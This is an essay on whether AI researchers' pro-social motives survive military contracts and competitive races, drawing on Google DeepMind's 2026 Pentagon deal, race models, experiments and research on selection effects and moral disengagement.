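# Do AI researchers' stated pro-social motives survive military and arms-race incentives?

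## The question and its terms

In 2018 Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, and its three co-founders signed a public pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. Bloomberg reported in *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) that Google agreed on 27 April 2026 to let the US Department of Defense use its AI systems for classified work, and that researchers at the company were protesting while the deal was being made.

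Many people who work on AI say that they do it for the good of humanity. Do such motives last once armed forces want the technology and rivals are racing to build it? The pledge and the contract do not settle that, because the people who signed the pledge, those who protested and those who approved the contract were not one group, and classified work covers much besides weapons. Google's actions are institutional conduct, meaning what a company, university or agency does, which can differ from what the people inside it want.

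A pro-social motive is a wish to benefit people in general, as distinct from a wish to gain pay, status or national advantage, or to satisfy curiosity. Most people with a pro-social motive also have some of the others. Outsiders see only the stated motive, which is the reason a person or organisation gives, whether or not it guides what they do.

### Whose motives

"AI researcher" covers academics, scientists and engineers in company laboratories, and founders or chief scientists who are also executives. The answer probably differs among these groups. An academic such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who has campaigned for years against autonomous weapons, has no product to withhold from an army. He gives up little by signing a pledge, and his influence comes mostly from his reputation.

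A scientist at a company can refuse a task or resign, but resigning means giving up a salary and any influence the job carried. How much either choice affects the employer's decisions depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given person or firm refused. Alex Turner worked on AI safety at DeepMind and left over the Pentagon contract. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) thought Google would not care about losing a hundred ordinary research engineers but might listen if about ten hard-to-replace people were ready to leave.

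Executives have more influence over the company's conduct and more reasons to go along with it. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and ran it until August 2026, when he became its chairman, as Axios reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Turner lists equity, relationships with colleagues, and a self-image tied to the company as pressures on a person in that position.

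In the spring of 2026 Turner asked people in all of these positions to oppose the deal, or to back Anthropic, a rival laboratory that was refusing similar terms. By his account, Russell criticised the Pentagon from a conference stage but never issued the statement he had agreed to seek. About 250 of Turner's colleagues signed a petition within a day or two. Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Hassabis passed Turner's draft contract terms to policy staff, who never sent Turner an assessment. This is one participant's account, and Turner warns that readers cannot verify how he characterises private conversations. Silence is also poor evidence about motive, because someone who says nothing may have stopped caring, may be frightened (Turner suspects that fear of the Trump administration played a part) or may think a statement would do no good.

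### What people say and what they promise

Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently through power grids. In her October 2026 resignation letter, she wrote of "a fantasy world where AI can help decarbonize grids, cut waste, protect ecosystems", and told her colleagues that they did not live in it. When Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, asked what had made her want to work there, she began with the laboratory's research atmosphere and called DeepMind "a dream company". She thus gave at least two reasons, the good that the technology might do and the pleasure of working near serious scientists, and nobody outside can say how much each mattered to her.

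Companies state motives too. Google's motto was "Don't be evil" until 2018, when the company replaced it with the softer "Do the right thing", according to TechCentral's *Google has made a dangerous U-turn on AI* (2025). Under its Charter, OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity. Such statements are nearly useless as tests of conduct because they don't specify what would violate them. Employees still hold their firms to them. In 2024 DeepMind staff circulated a letter, reported by TIME, arguing that any involvement with the military "goes against our mission statement and stated AI Principles".

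The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) is far more specific. Its signatories hold that no machine should ever be given "the decision to take a human life". They call on governments to pass laws against such weapons and, since those laws do not yet exist, promise to "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using them.

The institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, announced the pledge at an AI conference in Stockholm on 18 July 2018. *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018) reports that more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by then. Russell signed, as did Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive. WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons* lists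 the DeepMind co-founders Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman as signatories. Australian Defence Magazine's *Global tech leaders in pledge against autonomous weapons* lists Dean, then head of research at Google's AI division. The pledge's web page now shows 5,218 signatures, but not all are from AI researchers, since anyone can sign through a web form and the early signatories included a British member of parliament.

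Conn explains that the term excludes drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons. A signatory may therefore work for an army on logistics, translation or missile defence without breaking the pledge. The pledge does not require signatories to leave an employer that builds such weapons, and it has no means of enforcement.

It is unclear what counts as "support". Large AI models are dual use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, so a scientist who improves one for office work also improves it for every other customer. Turner argues that a signatory who stays at Google now supports autonomous weapons, because the company supplies its best models to a military that wants such weapons, and the company has signed away its ability to restrict how the military uses the models. He rejects the objection that failing to prohibit something is different from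 supporting it, because "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility".

Turner has a point about wilful ignorance, but his reading is very broad. GZERO Media noted in its report on the 2024 letter that Google was already selling cloud services to militaries, so on a broad enough reading of "support", the signatories at Google may have broken the pledge well before 2026. On the narrow reading, only people who knowingly contribute to a weapon break it, and almost nobody at an AI laboratory will ever be able to know whether their work does. The 2018 text does not specify which reading applies, so anyone who says that a particular signatory "broke the pledge" is assuming one of them.

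### Two kinds of pressure

Military demand and competition are separate incentives, though they usually occur together. If the world had a single AI company, its country's armed forces would still want its products. Google would still be trying to catch up with its rivals even if no army ever bought AI. Axios reported in *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) that Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months behind schedule in August 2026 and that several of the company's top researchers had gone to competing laboratories.

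Military demand takes several forms. One is direct payment. Reuters reported that in 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with major AI laboratories, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. That is a small sum for firms of this size, so payment is a weak explanation of what the largest of them do. Another form is contracts that bring a standing relationship with government, such as the agreements the War Department announced in 2026 with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks.

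Patriotism is another stated motive. According to the same announcement, the department and the companies shared the conviction that "American leadership in AI is indispensable to national security". Google's spokesperson similarly told reporters that the company was proud to provide AI services "in support of national security" (quoted in Washington Examiner, *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026).

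The incentives also include threats. Red lines are uses that a developer says it will not permit for any customer, and Anthropic's covered mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to replace the developer's restrictions with an "all lawful uses" clause, a contract term that lets the government use a model for anything the law allows. When Anthropic refused in February 2026, the government designated it a supply chain risk, as Transformer recounted in *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*.

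Competition between firms should also be treated separately from competition between states. A firm that falls behind loses customers and staff, while a state that falls behind may lose a war or fear that it will. An arms race, in the strict sense, is competition in which each side builds faster or more mainly because it fears the other side's progress, so competition for subscribers does not qualify, however intense. The 2018 pledge warned that a single group acting alone could set off an arms race in this sense. Executives often do not specify which kind of competition they mean. When Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025, Hassabis co-wrote a post about the change. *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) quotes its reference to "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", which could describe either firms or nations.

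The two pressures strengthen each other when suppliers are replaceable. An army with eight possible suppliers can drop one instead of bargaining over its conditions, as it would have to with a sole supplier. After the agreements of May 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT and other systems were to replace Anthropic's Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. The companies that signed could defend their decision by pointing to the other signatories. Fortune (2026) observed that Google could say it was hardly alone, and could also cite the legal and business risks of refusing. An executive who privately dislikes a contract can then reason, sometimes correctly, that refusing it would hurt the company and protect nobody.

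### What "survive" can mean

A motive can survive as a belief, if the person still wants to benefit people in general and still thinks that certain military uses would harm them. It can survive in action, if the person gives up money, position or influence because of it, which is stronger evidence of motive than words. It can also survive in its effects, if it changes what the institution does.

Researchers can keep a pro-social belief without it changing what their company does. On the day Google signed its AI deal with the Pentagon, more than 600 of its employees, many of them at DeepMind, sent an open letter urging the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject all classified work. "We want to see AI benefit humanity," they wrote, as quoted in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. The belief had plainly survived among those employees, at least as a stated one, but Google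 signed anyway. Because they chose to sign the letter, we cannot infer from it what the typical researcher at Google thought. They also appealed to the company's own interests, warning of "irreparable damage to Google's reputation, business, and role in the world", as quoted by IBTimes UK. If Google had turned the Pentagon down, nobody could have said with confidence whether it did so out of concern for humanity or for its brand.

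Actions that require personal sacrifice, such as resigning, fall between a researcher's beliefs and the institution's conduct. Turner resigned in June 2026, and Liguori and another DeepMind researcher, Andreas Kirsch, followed in October, as Mint reported in *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. Liguori's own work concerned power grids, but she left over what other parts of the company were doing. How much a researcher gives up by leaving varies, and a well-known one may give up very little because rival laboratories are hiring.

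Dean's motives are harder to judge. He signed the 2018 pledge, spoke out against mass surveillance in February 2026 and backed Anthropic in court in March, but stayed at Google when it signed the Pentagon deal in April. In August he left to found a company in which Google will invest, Axios reported. Turner credits him with honouring the pledge but concedes that no public information ties his departure to the deal. Without a stated reason, and with Google investing in the new company, his departure is weak evidence about his motives in either direction.

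Resignations can also move the average opinion inside a laboratory towards acceptance if the people who object most strongly leave, even though no individual has changed their mind. This is a selection effect, a change in a group's average views that comes from who joins and who leaves. Observers can mistake it for evidence that pressure has worn down the scientists' principles.

There are three competing explanations for such cases. The first is that pressure overrides good intentions. Turner wrote on his turntrout newsletter that pledges of conscience "often vaporize on contact with power", though he counts Anthropic as an exception. The second is that researchers' motives mostly persist while their employers change course, so a contract shows who has power inside a company but very little about what its scientists want. The third is that defence work can itself be pro-social, because armed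 forces protect people. A researcher who believes this can oppose autonomous weapons and help the Pentagon from the same motive.

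## The case that pressure overrides good intentions

On this view, AI researchers can be sincere about their motives and still act against them without ever deciding to give up a principle. A researcher who wants to benefit humanity may cut corners because a rival is close behind, or shape a project to suit the agency that pays for it. Colleagues who would have objected may have already left, and the researcher may have gradually come to think of the work as harmless.

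### Competition

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

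A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who builds the AI as long as it is safe, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

If two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing safety below s − Δ. It would then succeed with probability just under s − Δ. The follower values its own success at 1, so undercutting is also worth just under s − Δ. If the follower stands back, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. The follower therefore stands back as long as s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses s = min(1, Δ/e), which is the result Armstrong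 and colleagues give.

For a lead of Δ = 0.2, the formula gives these values:

| Enmity e | Leader's safety s | Chance of disaster | Value to follower of standing back | Value to follower of undercutting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0% | 0.9 | 0.8 |

No team in this model gains anything from a disaster. At e = 0.4, each team values a rival's safe success more than half as much as its own, yet two such teams still face a 50% chance of disaster. Decent people can end up cutting safety because a leader that took more care would lose to a follower that takes even fewer precautions.

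But motives still matter in the model, because they affect enmity (e). The same lead becomes perfectly safe once enmity falls to 0.2. If capabilities vary evenly between 0 and 1, the paper's general formula gives two teams an average disaster risk of 67% at e = 1 and 42% at e = 0.5. With five teams at e = 0.5, the risk is again 67%, so adding teams can cancel the benefit of lower enmity. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

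However, enmity can also come from a pro-social motive. A laboratory may fear a rival's success because it would lose money, or because it sincerely believes that the rival's government would use AI to oppress people. Both fears do the same damage in the formula.

The paper gives every team the same enmity, e, but the derivation above uses only the follower's. A leader with no enmity, facing a follower with e = 1, still ends up at s = 0.2. Its goodwill would help only if it could commit to full safety and let the follower overtake. The follower would then win with safety just under 0.8, cutting the chance of disaster from 80% to about 20%. At these numbers, the leader would refuse to let the follower win this way only if its own enmity were above 0.75, which is a strong aversion to the rival winning.

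Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in their footnotes that the model leaves out a great deal. In reality, teams may differ in enmity and may be unsure how capable their rivals are. Each team in the model also chooses only once, so none can slow down, watch its rivals and respond. The paper's surprising finding that teams take greater risks the more they know about each other's capabilities has not held up in general. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) concludes that publicly known capabilities are less dangerous than privately known ones, except in races where a small lead nearly settles who wins.

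The results change more when firms can respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes more likely the further the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Both firms race when the risk is low and hold back to let safety research catch up when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can persist, depending largely on what each firm expects of the other. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

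The firms in this model care only about profit but sometimes hold back anyway, which counts against the idea that competition always ends in recklessness. Fudenberg and Koh add in a footnote that firms that also cared about losses to society would find it easier to hold back. Good motives therefore make restraint possible under more conditions, though they don't guarantee it.

Other theorists disagree about whether fear of a catastrophe restrains anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that rivals will race however large the catastrophe would be. Because it would hit both sides no matter who caused it, it does not affect how either side compares moving first with moving second. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) argues that restraint depends on how fast the risk grows with each advance, so a severe but constant danger cannot stop a race. These conclusions follow from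 different assumptions about the technology, and nobody yet knows which assumptions are right. The models show that competition can defeat good intentions, but not how often it does.

There is much less direct evidence than theory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage, for example by losing market share while they test a model for longer. It also notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is limited evidence so far on how well these work in the long term.

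In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested the question with 338 online participants, who played a game in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it a step and a half and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would lose all earnings from the game, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

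Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% behaved no more safely than those facing 60%, and a separate test of appetite for risk did not predict who would choose Unsafe. When the researchers explored the data afterwards, they found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if the opponent had just done so. In the two fullest versions of the analysis, this nearly doubled the odds for a player who was level in the race and had played Safe. The evidence for an effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker, because being ahead made a significant difference in only one of those two versions.

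The experiment is evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking, but players risked only their own earnings. It therefore cannot show how competition affects concern for others, which is the motive at issue here.

Military work also differs from the race in these models. A company that draws a red line on autonomous weapons loses contracts, but it can continue its research as fast as before and still has its other customers. The race models fit governments better, if each believes that the other's success would be a disaster, though whether the United States and China are in an arms race is disputed. A supplier faces the simpler pressure of being replaceable, since a competitor may accept the terms it refuses.

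### Money and "basic research"

In the United States, the Pentagon often pays for academics' research. Carnegie Mellon University, a leading centre of AI research, gets 42% of its research funding from the Department of Defense, according to Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*. The department's AI spending has also grown quickly. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), in *The implicated scientist*, cite a sixteenfold rise in its potential value, from $269 million in 2022 to $4.3 billion in 2023. Potential value is a generous measure, and Widder and colleagues cite a count by which defence spending on AI nearly tripled over the same period.

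Widder and colleagues studied grant solicitations, which invite researchers to propose projects, to see what the Department of Defense asks for in return. They downloaded 46,175 solicitations from the US government's grants website, of which 9,292 came from the department. Keeping only PDF files left 7,187 documents, dating from late 2007 to late 2023. They made the collection searchable, grouped successive editions of recurring calls, and used a statistical model to sort passages into 40 topics. Then they read selected calls closely. They describe the results as indicative and do not claim to have surveyed the whole collection.

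Many scientists see a moral boundary between basic research, which seeks knowledge with no particular use in mind, and applied research, and will take military money only for basic research. Widder and colleagues mainly challenge this distinction, and they found that military funding calls often blur it. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship offers money for "blue sky" research and quotes the Defense Department's definition of basic research. But it also requires that the work relate to long-term national security needs, and its aims include training students "for the defense workforce". An Army call for research on lidar, which measures distance with lasers, suggests that the results could support "field artillery targeting". Another call invites basic research on an "Internet of Battlefield Things".

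Widder and colleagues also describe a recurring pattern they call the "one small problem" caveat. In these funding calls, the funder praises a technique, names the obstacle that keeps it from working under military conditions, and offers money to remove it. A 2021 call, for instance, praised the "dramatic success" of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error) at games such as chess and Go, but questioned whether it would work on "problems of practical interest". A scientist who takes such a grant gets an interesting and respectable technical problem, and can work on it from day to day without thinking about weapons.

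Widder and colleagues argue that the label "basic research" lets scientists take military money and regard the eventual use of their work as somebody else's responsibility. Applicants also learn to describe their research problems in the Defense Department's terms, because doing so improves their chances of funding. If they are right, scientists accept military funding without ever considering whether they object to it.

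There is good evidence of what the agencies want, but almost none of what happens in researchers' minds. A solicitation shows what an agency hoped to buy, but not which projects won money or what the winners thought they were doing. Some applicants presumably write the required paragraph about national security and then study what they had already planned to study. Widder and colleagues did not interview researchers, and they write that attributing intent is not really their aim.

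Academics also influence the military. Techniques that became fashionable among them turned up in the solicitations soon afterwards, which is why Widder and colleagues speak of "mutual enlistment". Receiving military money evidently did not stop Sireesh Gururaja, the paper's second author, from criticising it. In the acknowledgements, he thanks the military for partly funding his work, though not this project.

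### Who leaves and who stays

Selection effects can quickly reduce opposition to military work within a laboratory. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, 300 of whom object to such work. If 100 of the objectors resign and the laboratory replaces them with people who don't mind, the share of objectors falls from 30% to 20%. After a few more rounds of this, hardly any researchers would be left who would sign a petition against military work.

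*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites the 2024 resignations of well-known safety researchers from leading laboratories as evidence that the laboratories were trading safety for speed. Those who left included members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable AI under control. The researchers complained that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. Their departures also removed some of the people most likely to resist that trade-off from the laboratories.

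People also select themselves before they join. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, tested whether jobs that the public considers immoral, such as those in tobacco and weapons, attract workers who mind immorality less. They reason that a worker takes a job if the wage makes up for the effort and the discomfort of doing something wrong. The most scrupulous workers feel this discomfort most, so they drop out first, and employers have to pay more to fill the jobs.

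Schneider and colleagues found that Swiss industries with a worse moral reputation paid more, even after adjusting for many differences between workers and jobs. They then set up laboratory labour markets in which participants named the lowest wage they would accept for a task. In one version, the task involved making a dishonest statement and reducing a donation to a good cause. Only in that version, participants who had earlier shown less aversion to acting immorally got more of the jobs.

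A second experiment came closer to the dilemma of an AI researcher deciding whether to stay. The number of jobs was fixed, so a person who refused one left it to somebody else. Whoever took the job could pay to reduce the harm it did, so a person who cared only about results should have wanted it in order to do it less harmfully. The more moral participants still tended to avoid it. Schneider and colleagues conclude that such people want to keep out of immoral work even when keeping out does no good. If AI researchers behave the same way, the people who would press hardest for limits on a military contract are also the most likely to leave.

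In that experiment, however, workers in the immoral job paid to reduce harm more often than workers in a corresponding moral job paid to increase the benefit. Schneider and colleagues did not expect this and have no firm explanation. They suggest that higher pay may have made people more generous, or that some were making up for having taken the job. So people who stay in such jobs are not necessarily indifferent to the harm.

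It is unclear how far this applies to AI, because the participants all faced a task that most people would call wrong, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether defence work is wrong. A scientist who thinks a democracy needs good weapons has no discomfort to overcome, and may join a defence project out of conscience. Departures would then reflect people's opinions about war, not how much they care about humanity.

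At Google DeepMind, Turner, Liguori and Kirsch resigned, while more than 600 Google employees signed the letter against classified work. Unless many others left quietly, resignations can only have changed the average opinion there slightly. Other people may have decided not to apply, but nobody outside the company can count them.

### Self-justification

Researchers who stay may also find ways to be comfortable with the work. Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford University, studied how people with ordinary moral standards come to do harm. A moral standard restrains people only when they apply it to what they are doing. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, Bandura (1999) argued that people have many ways of not applying their standards, which he called moral disengagement.

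In a later article, *Selective Moral Disengagement* (2002), he grouped these techniques by what they act on. Some present the conduct as honourable or describe it in sanitised language. Others minimise the person's own role by passing responsibility to somebody else or spreading it across a group. People can also play down the harm, or blame and dehumanise the victims.

*AI virtues* (2020) applies the idea to people who build AI. Its list includes changing one's definition of what is ethical and avoiding information about the bad effects of one's own work. The second is close to what Turner accuses Google of when he writes about a blindfold.

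Widder and colleagues describe a possible case of a shifting definition at Carnegie Mellon. In a debate over military money, the university's School of Computer Science distinguished between weapons research and "non-weapons" research. It counted an autonomous tactical vehicle named Crusher as non-weapons work because the university itself had not mounted any weapons on it. A researcher's limits could loosen in a similar way, from "no military work" to "no weapons", then to "no weapon in which our system makes the decision to fire", and then to "no such weapon without suitable oversight". Each step is small and has some justification, and a person who takes all of them can truthfully say at every stage that they oppose harmful uses of AI.

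The Crusher case, however, shows only where the school drew the line, not that anyone had moved it. Scientists can also see harm narrowly without a military contract. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) reports that developers thought of harm mainly as physical harm, overlooked wider effects on society, and left the main responsibility to the user, however responsible they were in other ways. Developers who already think like this have little to rationalise when the user is an army.

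Moral disengagement is the mechanism that best explains how people can sincerely profess a pro-social motive that no longer guides what they do. Asking them about their values would reveal nothing, because their values have not changed. This also makes it easy to accuse someone of moral disengagement without being able to prove it. A person deceiving themselves about a defence contract will say that it serves a higher end, but so will a person who has thought carefully and concluded that their country needs defending. Bandura's list describes types of justification but contains no test of whether a particular one is sound. Anyone who makes the accusation must first show that the researcher's work does harm, which is usually the point in dispute with military AI.

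### Researchers as "implicated subjects"

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, AI researchers at the Mila institute in Montreal, try to avoid the problem of motives altogether. Their argument, which they presented in 2026 at a workshop on AI and peace, relies on the scholar Michael Rothberg's term "implicated subjects" for people who share in power and privilege but do not directly cause harm. Such people contribute to a harmful system or benefit from it, but they neither started it nor control it.

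Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia argue that AI researchers are implicated in what weapons built with their methods do, whatever the researchers intended. Armed forces have funded AI research since the field's early years and have influenced its agenda through that funding. Large technology companies, which contribute about a quarter of the papers at academic AI conferences, also supply armies and work with weapons manufacturers. Methods that researchers develop in this network become components of weapons, and the researchers receive grants, high salaries, travel and status.

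The claim that pressure overrides good intentions is plausible if it is about how research gets used, because AI is dual use and a researcher's good intentions may do nothing to keep the work out of a weapon. The work can end up there even if the researcher's motives have not weakened.

For the same reason, the concept of implication cannot support the view that pressure overrides good intentions. Suppose one researcher joined a laboratory to build better weapons, while a colleague joined to work on medicine and has signed every petition against military contracts. They contribute to the same models and draw similar salaries, so both are implicated by Rothberg's definition. The second researcher would be implicated whether or not their motive had survived, so the concept cannot be used to tell whether it has. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia would probably accept this, because they write that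 implication describes a person's social and economic position and does not suggest blame or guilt.

They urge colleagues to refuse military funding where they can, form unions, and join petitions and strikes. This advice would be pointless if researchers no longer cared what their work was used for. They also recognise that early-career researchers often have little freedom to act, that foreign students may run greater risks by protesting than local ones, and that tenured professors can influence which funding and partnerships their institutions accept. A tenured professor's silence about a military grant is therefore better evidence of indifference than a foreign doctoral student's.

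## The case that motives persist when employers change course

An AI company's contract with an army reflects what its executives, investors and customers settled on. It is evidence about the company's researchers only to the extent that they could have stopped it. Suppose an outsider thinks a laboratory's staff are equally likely to be content with military work or mostly against it. The executives would sign with a probability of 90% if the staff were content and 80% if most of them objected. A signed contract should then raise the outsider's estimate of the chance that the staff are content from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. If objectors had enough power to cut the 80% to 20%, the same contract would raise the estimate to about 82%.

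The less power researchers have, the less an employer's contracts reveal about what those researchers want. This helps the case that their motives persist, but researchers without power can do little good with those motives.

### What separates researchers from contracts

Executives usually decide whether a company takes on military work. Microsoft's work for Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, goes back to a 2021 meeting between chief executive Satya Nadella and the unit's commander. According to Tech Times' *Microsoft Removes Israel General Manager After Azure Stored 200 Million Hours* (2026), which draws on Guardian reporting, Nadella agreed to give the unit a separate area of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The engineers who keep Azure running have no say in such meetings.

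Secrecy keeps researchers from knowing what they might object to. Microsoft maintains that even Nadella did not know the unit would store intercepted civilian phone calls, and its investigators concluded that managers at its Israeli subsidiary had not been fully open with headquarters. Microsoft has an interest in this account, but if it is even roughly right, one can infer almost nothing about an ordinary employee's conscience from the fact that they kept working there during those years.

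Large companies also divide the work so finely that people may not know what they are contributing to. For *The Future of Tech Labor*, Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 44 people in the United States who were organising unions or protests at technology workplaces. One had labelled data and later realised that this work might have helped to train AI weapons. "Nobody asked me if it was okay," this worker told them.

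Those who do know may have too much to lose by objecting. Many AI researchers are paid partly in shares, so a protest that hurts the company also hurts them and their colleagues. At one start-up that Sum and colleagues describe, investors withdrew their money after a union campaign became public. The company's valuation fell, which mattered to the many employees who held a stake in it, and managers warned that voting for the union might put the company out of business. Foreign staff may also risk their right to stay in the country. Many skilled foreigners in the American technology industry hold H-1B visas, which tie their immigration status to their employer. The organisers reported that colleagues on these visas avoided publicly supporting a union for fear of deportation.

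Legal terms can silence people even after they leave. In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), a study of protest among AI researchers and engineers, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge points out that technology companies widely use non-disclosure agreements, which forbid staff to reveal confidential information. A non-disparagement clause is broader, since it forbids a former employee to criticise the company at all, even using only public facts. The public therefore hears mainly from people who never signed such terms or can bear the consequences of breaking them.

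All this explains how a motive could persist without anyone outside noticing, but it doesn't show that the motive did persist.

### What a dissenting researcher can do

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard classification in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who dislike what an organisation is doing can leave it (exit) or try to change it from within or by protesting (voice). Loyalty is an attachment to the organisation that makes them slower to leave, and sometimes readier to complain, because they want it to improve. For an AI researcher who objects to a military contract, the options look roughly like this:

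| Choice | Cost to the researcher | Likely effect on the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Leave quietly | Salary, shares not yet earned, perhaps a visa | Small, unless the person is hard to replace |
| Leave and say why | The same, plus legal risk and wary future employers | Bad publicity and an example to colleagues, but one objector fewer inside |
| Object internally | Little at first, though managers may remember it | Depends on how many join in and whether they might leave |
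| Protest publicly or leak documents | Possible dismissal, arrest or a lawsuit | Potentially large if outsiders learn something new |
| Stay out of loyalty and say nothing | Discomfort | None for now, though the person can still object later |

Exit and voice work best together. Managers can ignore a petition if they are sure none of its signers will leave, and they may learn nothing from a resignation without an explanation. In July 2026 a Microsoft technician in Italy tried to combine the two. The Israeli news site ynet (2026) reported that he resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200 and appealed to his colleagues as the people who build Microsoft's technology.

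Staff who protest without resigning may lose their jobs anyway. The New Arab reported that a dozen Microsoft employees were fired or arrested after protests over the company's role in the war in Gaza. Leaving over ethical concerns also seems to have been fairly common among people in AI, at least before 2020. A small British survey that Belfield cites found that 16% of them had left a company over products they thought harmful.

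### "Somebody else will do it"

According to the replaceability argument, refusal achieves nothing. If one researcher declines to work on a targeting system, the company will assign another, and the people it targets will be no safer. The researcher who refused will have lost a salary and any chance to make the system less dangerous. Executives can make the same argument about their companies.

The argument that someone else would do the work anyway is a good one if the replacement is immediate, equally capable and equally willing. Often one of these conditions fails. The effect of a refusal is the difference between what happens with the original researcher and what happens with the replacement. If a system would take 12 months with the original researcher and 15 without, the refusal delays it by three months. That delay may achieve nothing, give a parliament time to pass a law, or lead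 to deaths that the system would have prevented.

AI researchers are harder to replace because they are scarce. In 2019 Demis Hassabis, then running DeepMind, advised them to "vote with their feet" because there were not enough of them to go around (quoted in Belfield). Belfield also cites a report that AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock, which companies would not pay if replacements were easy to find.

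However, a researcher's scarcity matters most while a model is being built, and a military customer may arrive after the model is finished. Belfield foresaw part of this problem when he warned that companies might need less specialised staff if they moved from research to applying existing technology. Selling an existing model to an army is one such application. The people who were hardest to replace may have finished their work years earlier, for an entirely civilian purpose.

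Refusals can also raise costs without stopping the work. An employer may have to pay more to fill the post, as Schneider and colleagues' findings on immoral work suggest, or move a good engineer from another project. When a company refuses, an army may have to transfer its data and retrain its staff. These costs can be too small to matter to a rich government. The Pentagon, for example, had several suppliers ready when it decided to replace Anthropic's Claude.

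The last reply is that one person's refusal can encourage others to refuse. Suppose only ten engineers could do a job, and each dislikes it but accepts because the other nine would. Each is right that they could be replaced, but if all ten refused, the employer would have no one to do the job. By refusing publicly, one engineer shows the other nine that they are not alone. This reply depends on how likely others are to follow, and ten refusals would matter little to an employer with hundreds of willing applicants.

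People who refuse on principle, as the more moral participants in Schneider and colleagues' second experiment seemed to, do so regardless of whether someone else would do the work. So a researcher who quits and one who stays because "somebody else will do it" may want the same thing for the world and disagree only about whether quitting helps.

### How much bargaining power AI workers have

Belfield wrote when AI researchers seemed to have a lot of power. He reviewed their activism from 2013 to 2019, including the campaign against autonomous weapons and the letter that about 3,000 Google employees signed against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. Google then declined to renew the contract. Belfield attributed these successes partly to bargaining power, which depends on how much each side can make the other lose if they fail to agree.

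He assessed this power using five factors from research on labour relations, and thought that four favoured the workers. Their employers sold products that needed constant upkeep and relied on consumers' goodwill. The work required rare skills, demand for those skills exceeded supply, and the researchers were fairly committed to acting together. The fifth factor, the structure of bargaining, favoured employers because few technology workers belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

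Belfield did not assume this would last. Estimates of the number of AI specialists ranged from 22,400 to 300,000, universities were training more, and nobody knew whether demand would keep up. He also thought newcomers might feel less attached to a community whose members had all once attended the same small conferences.

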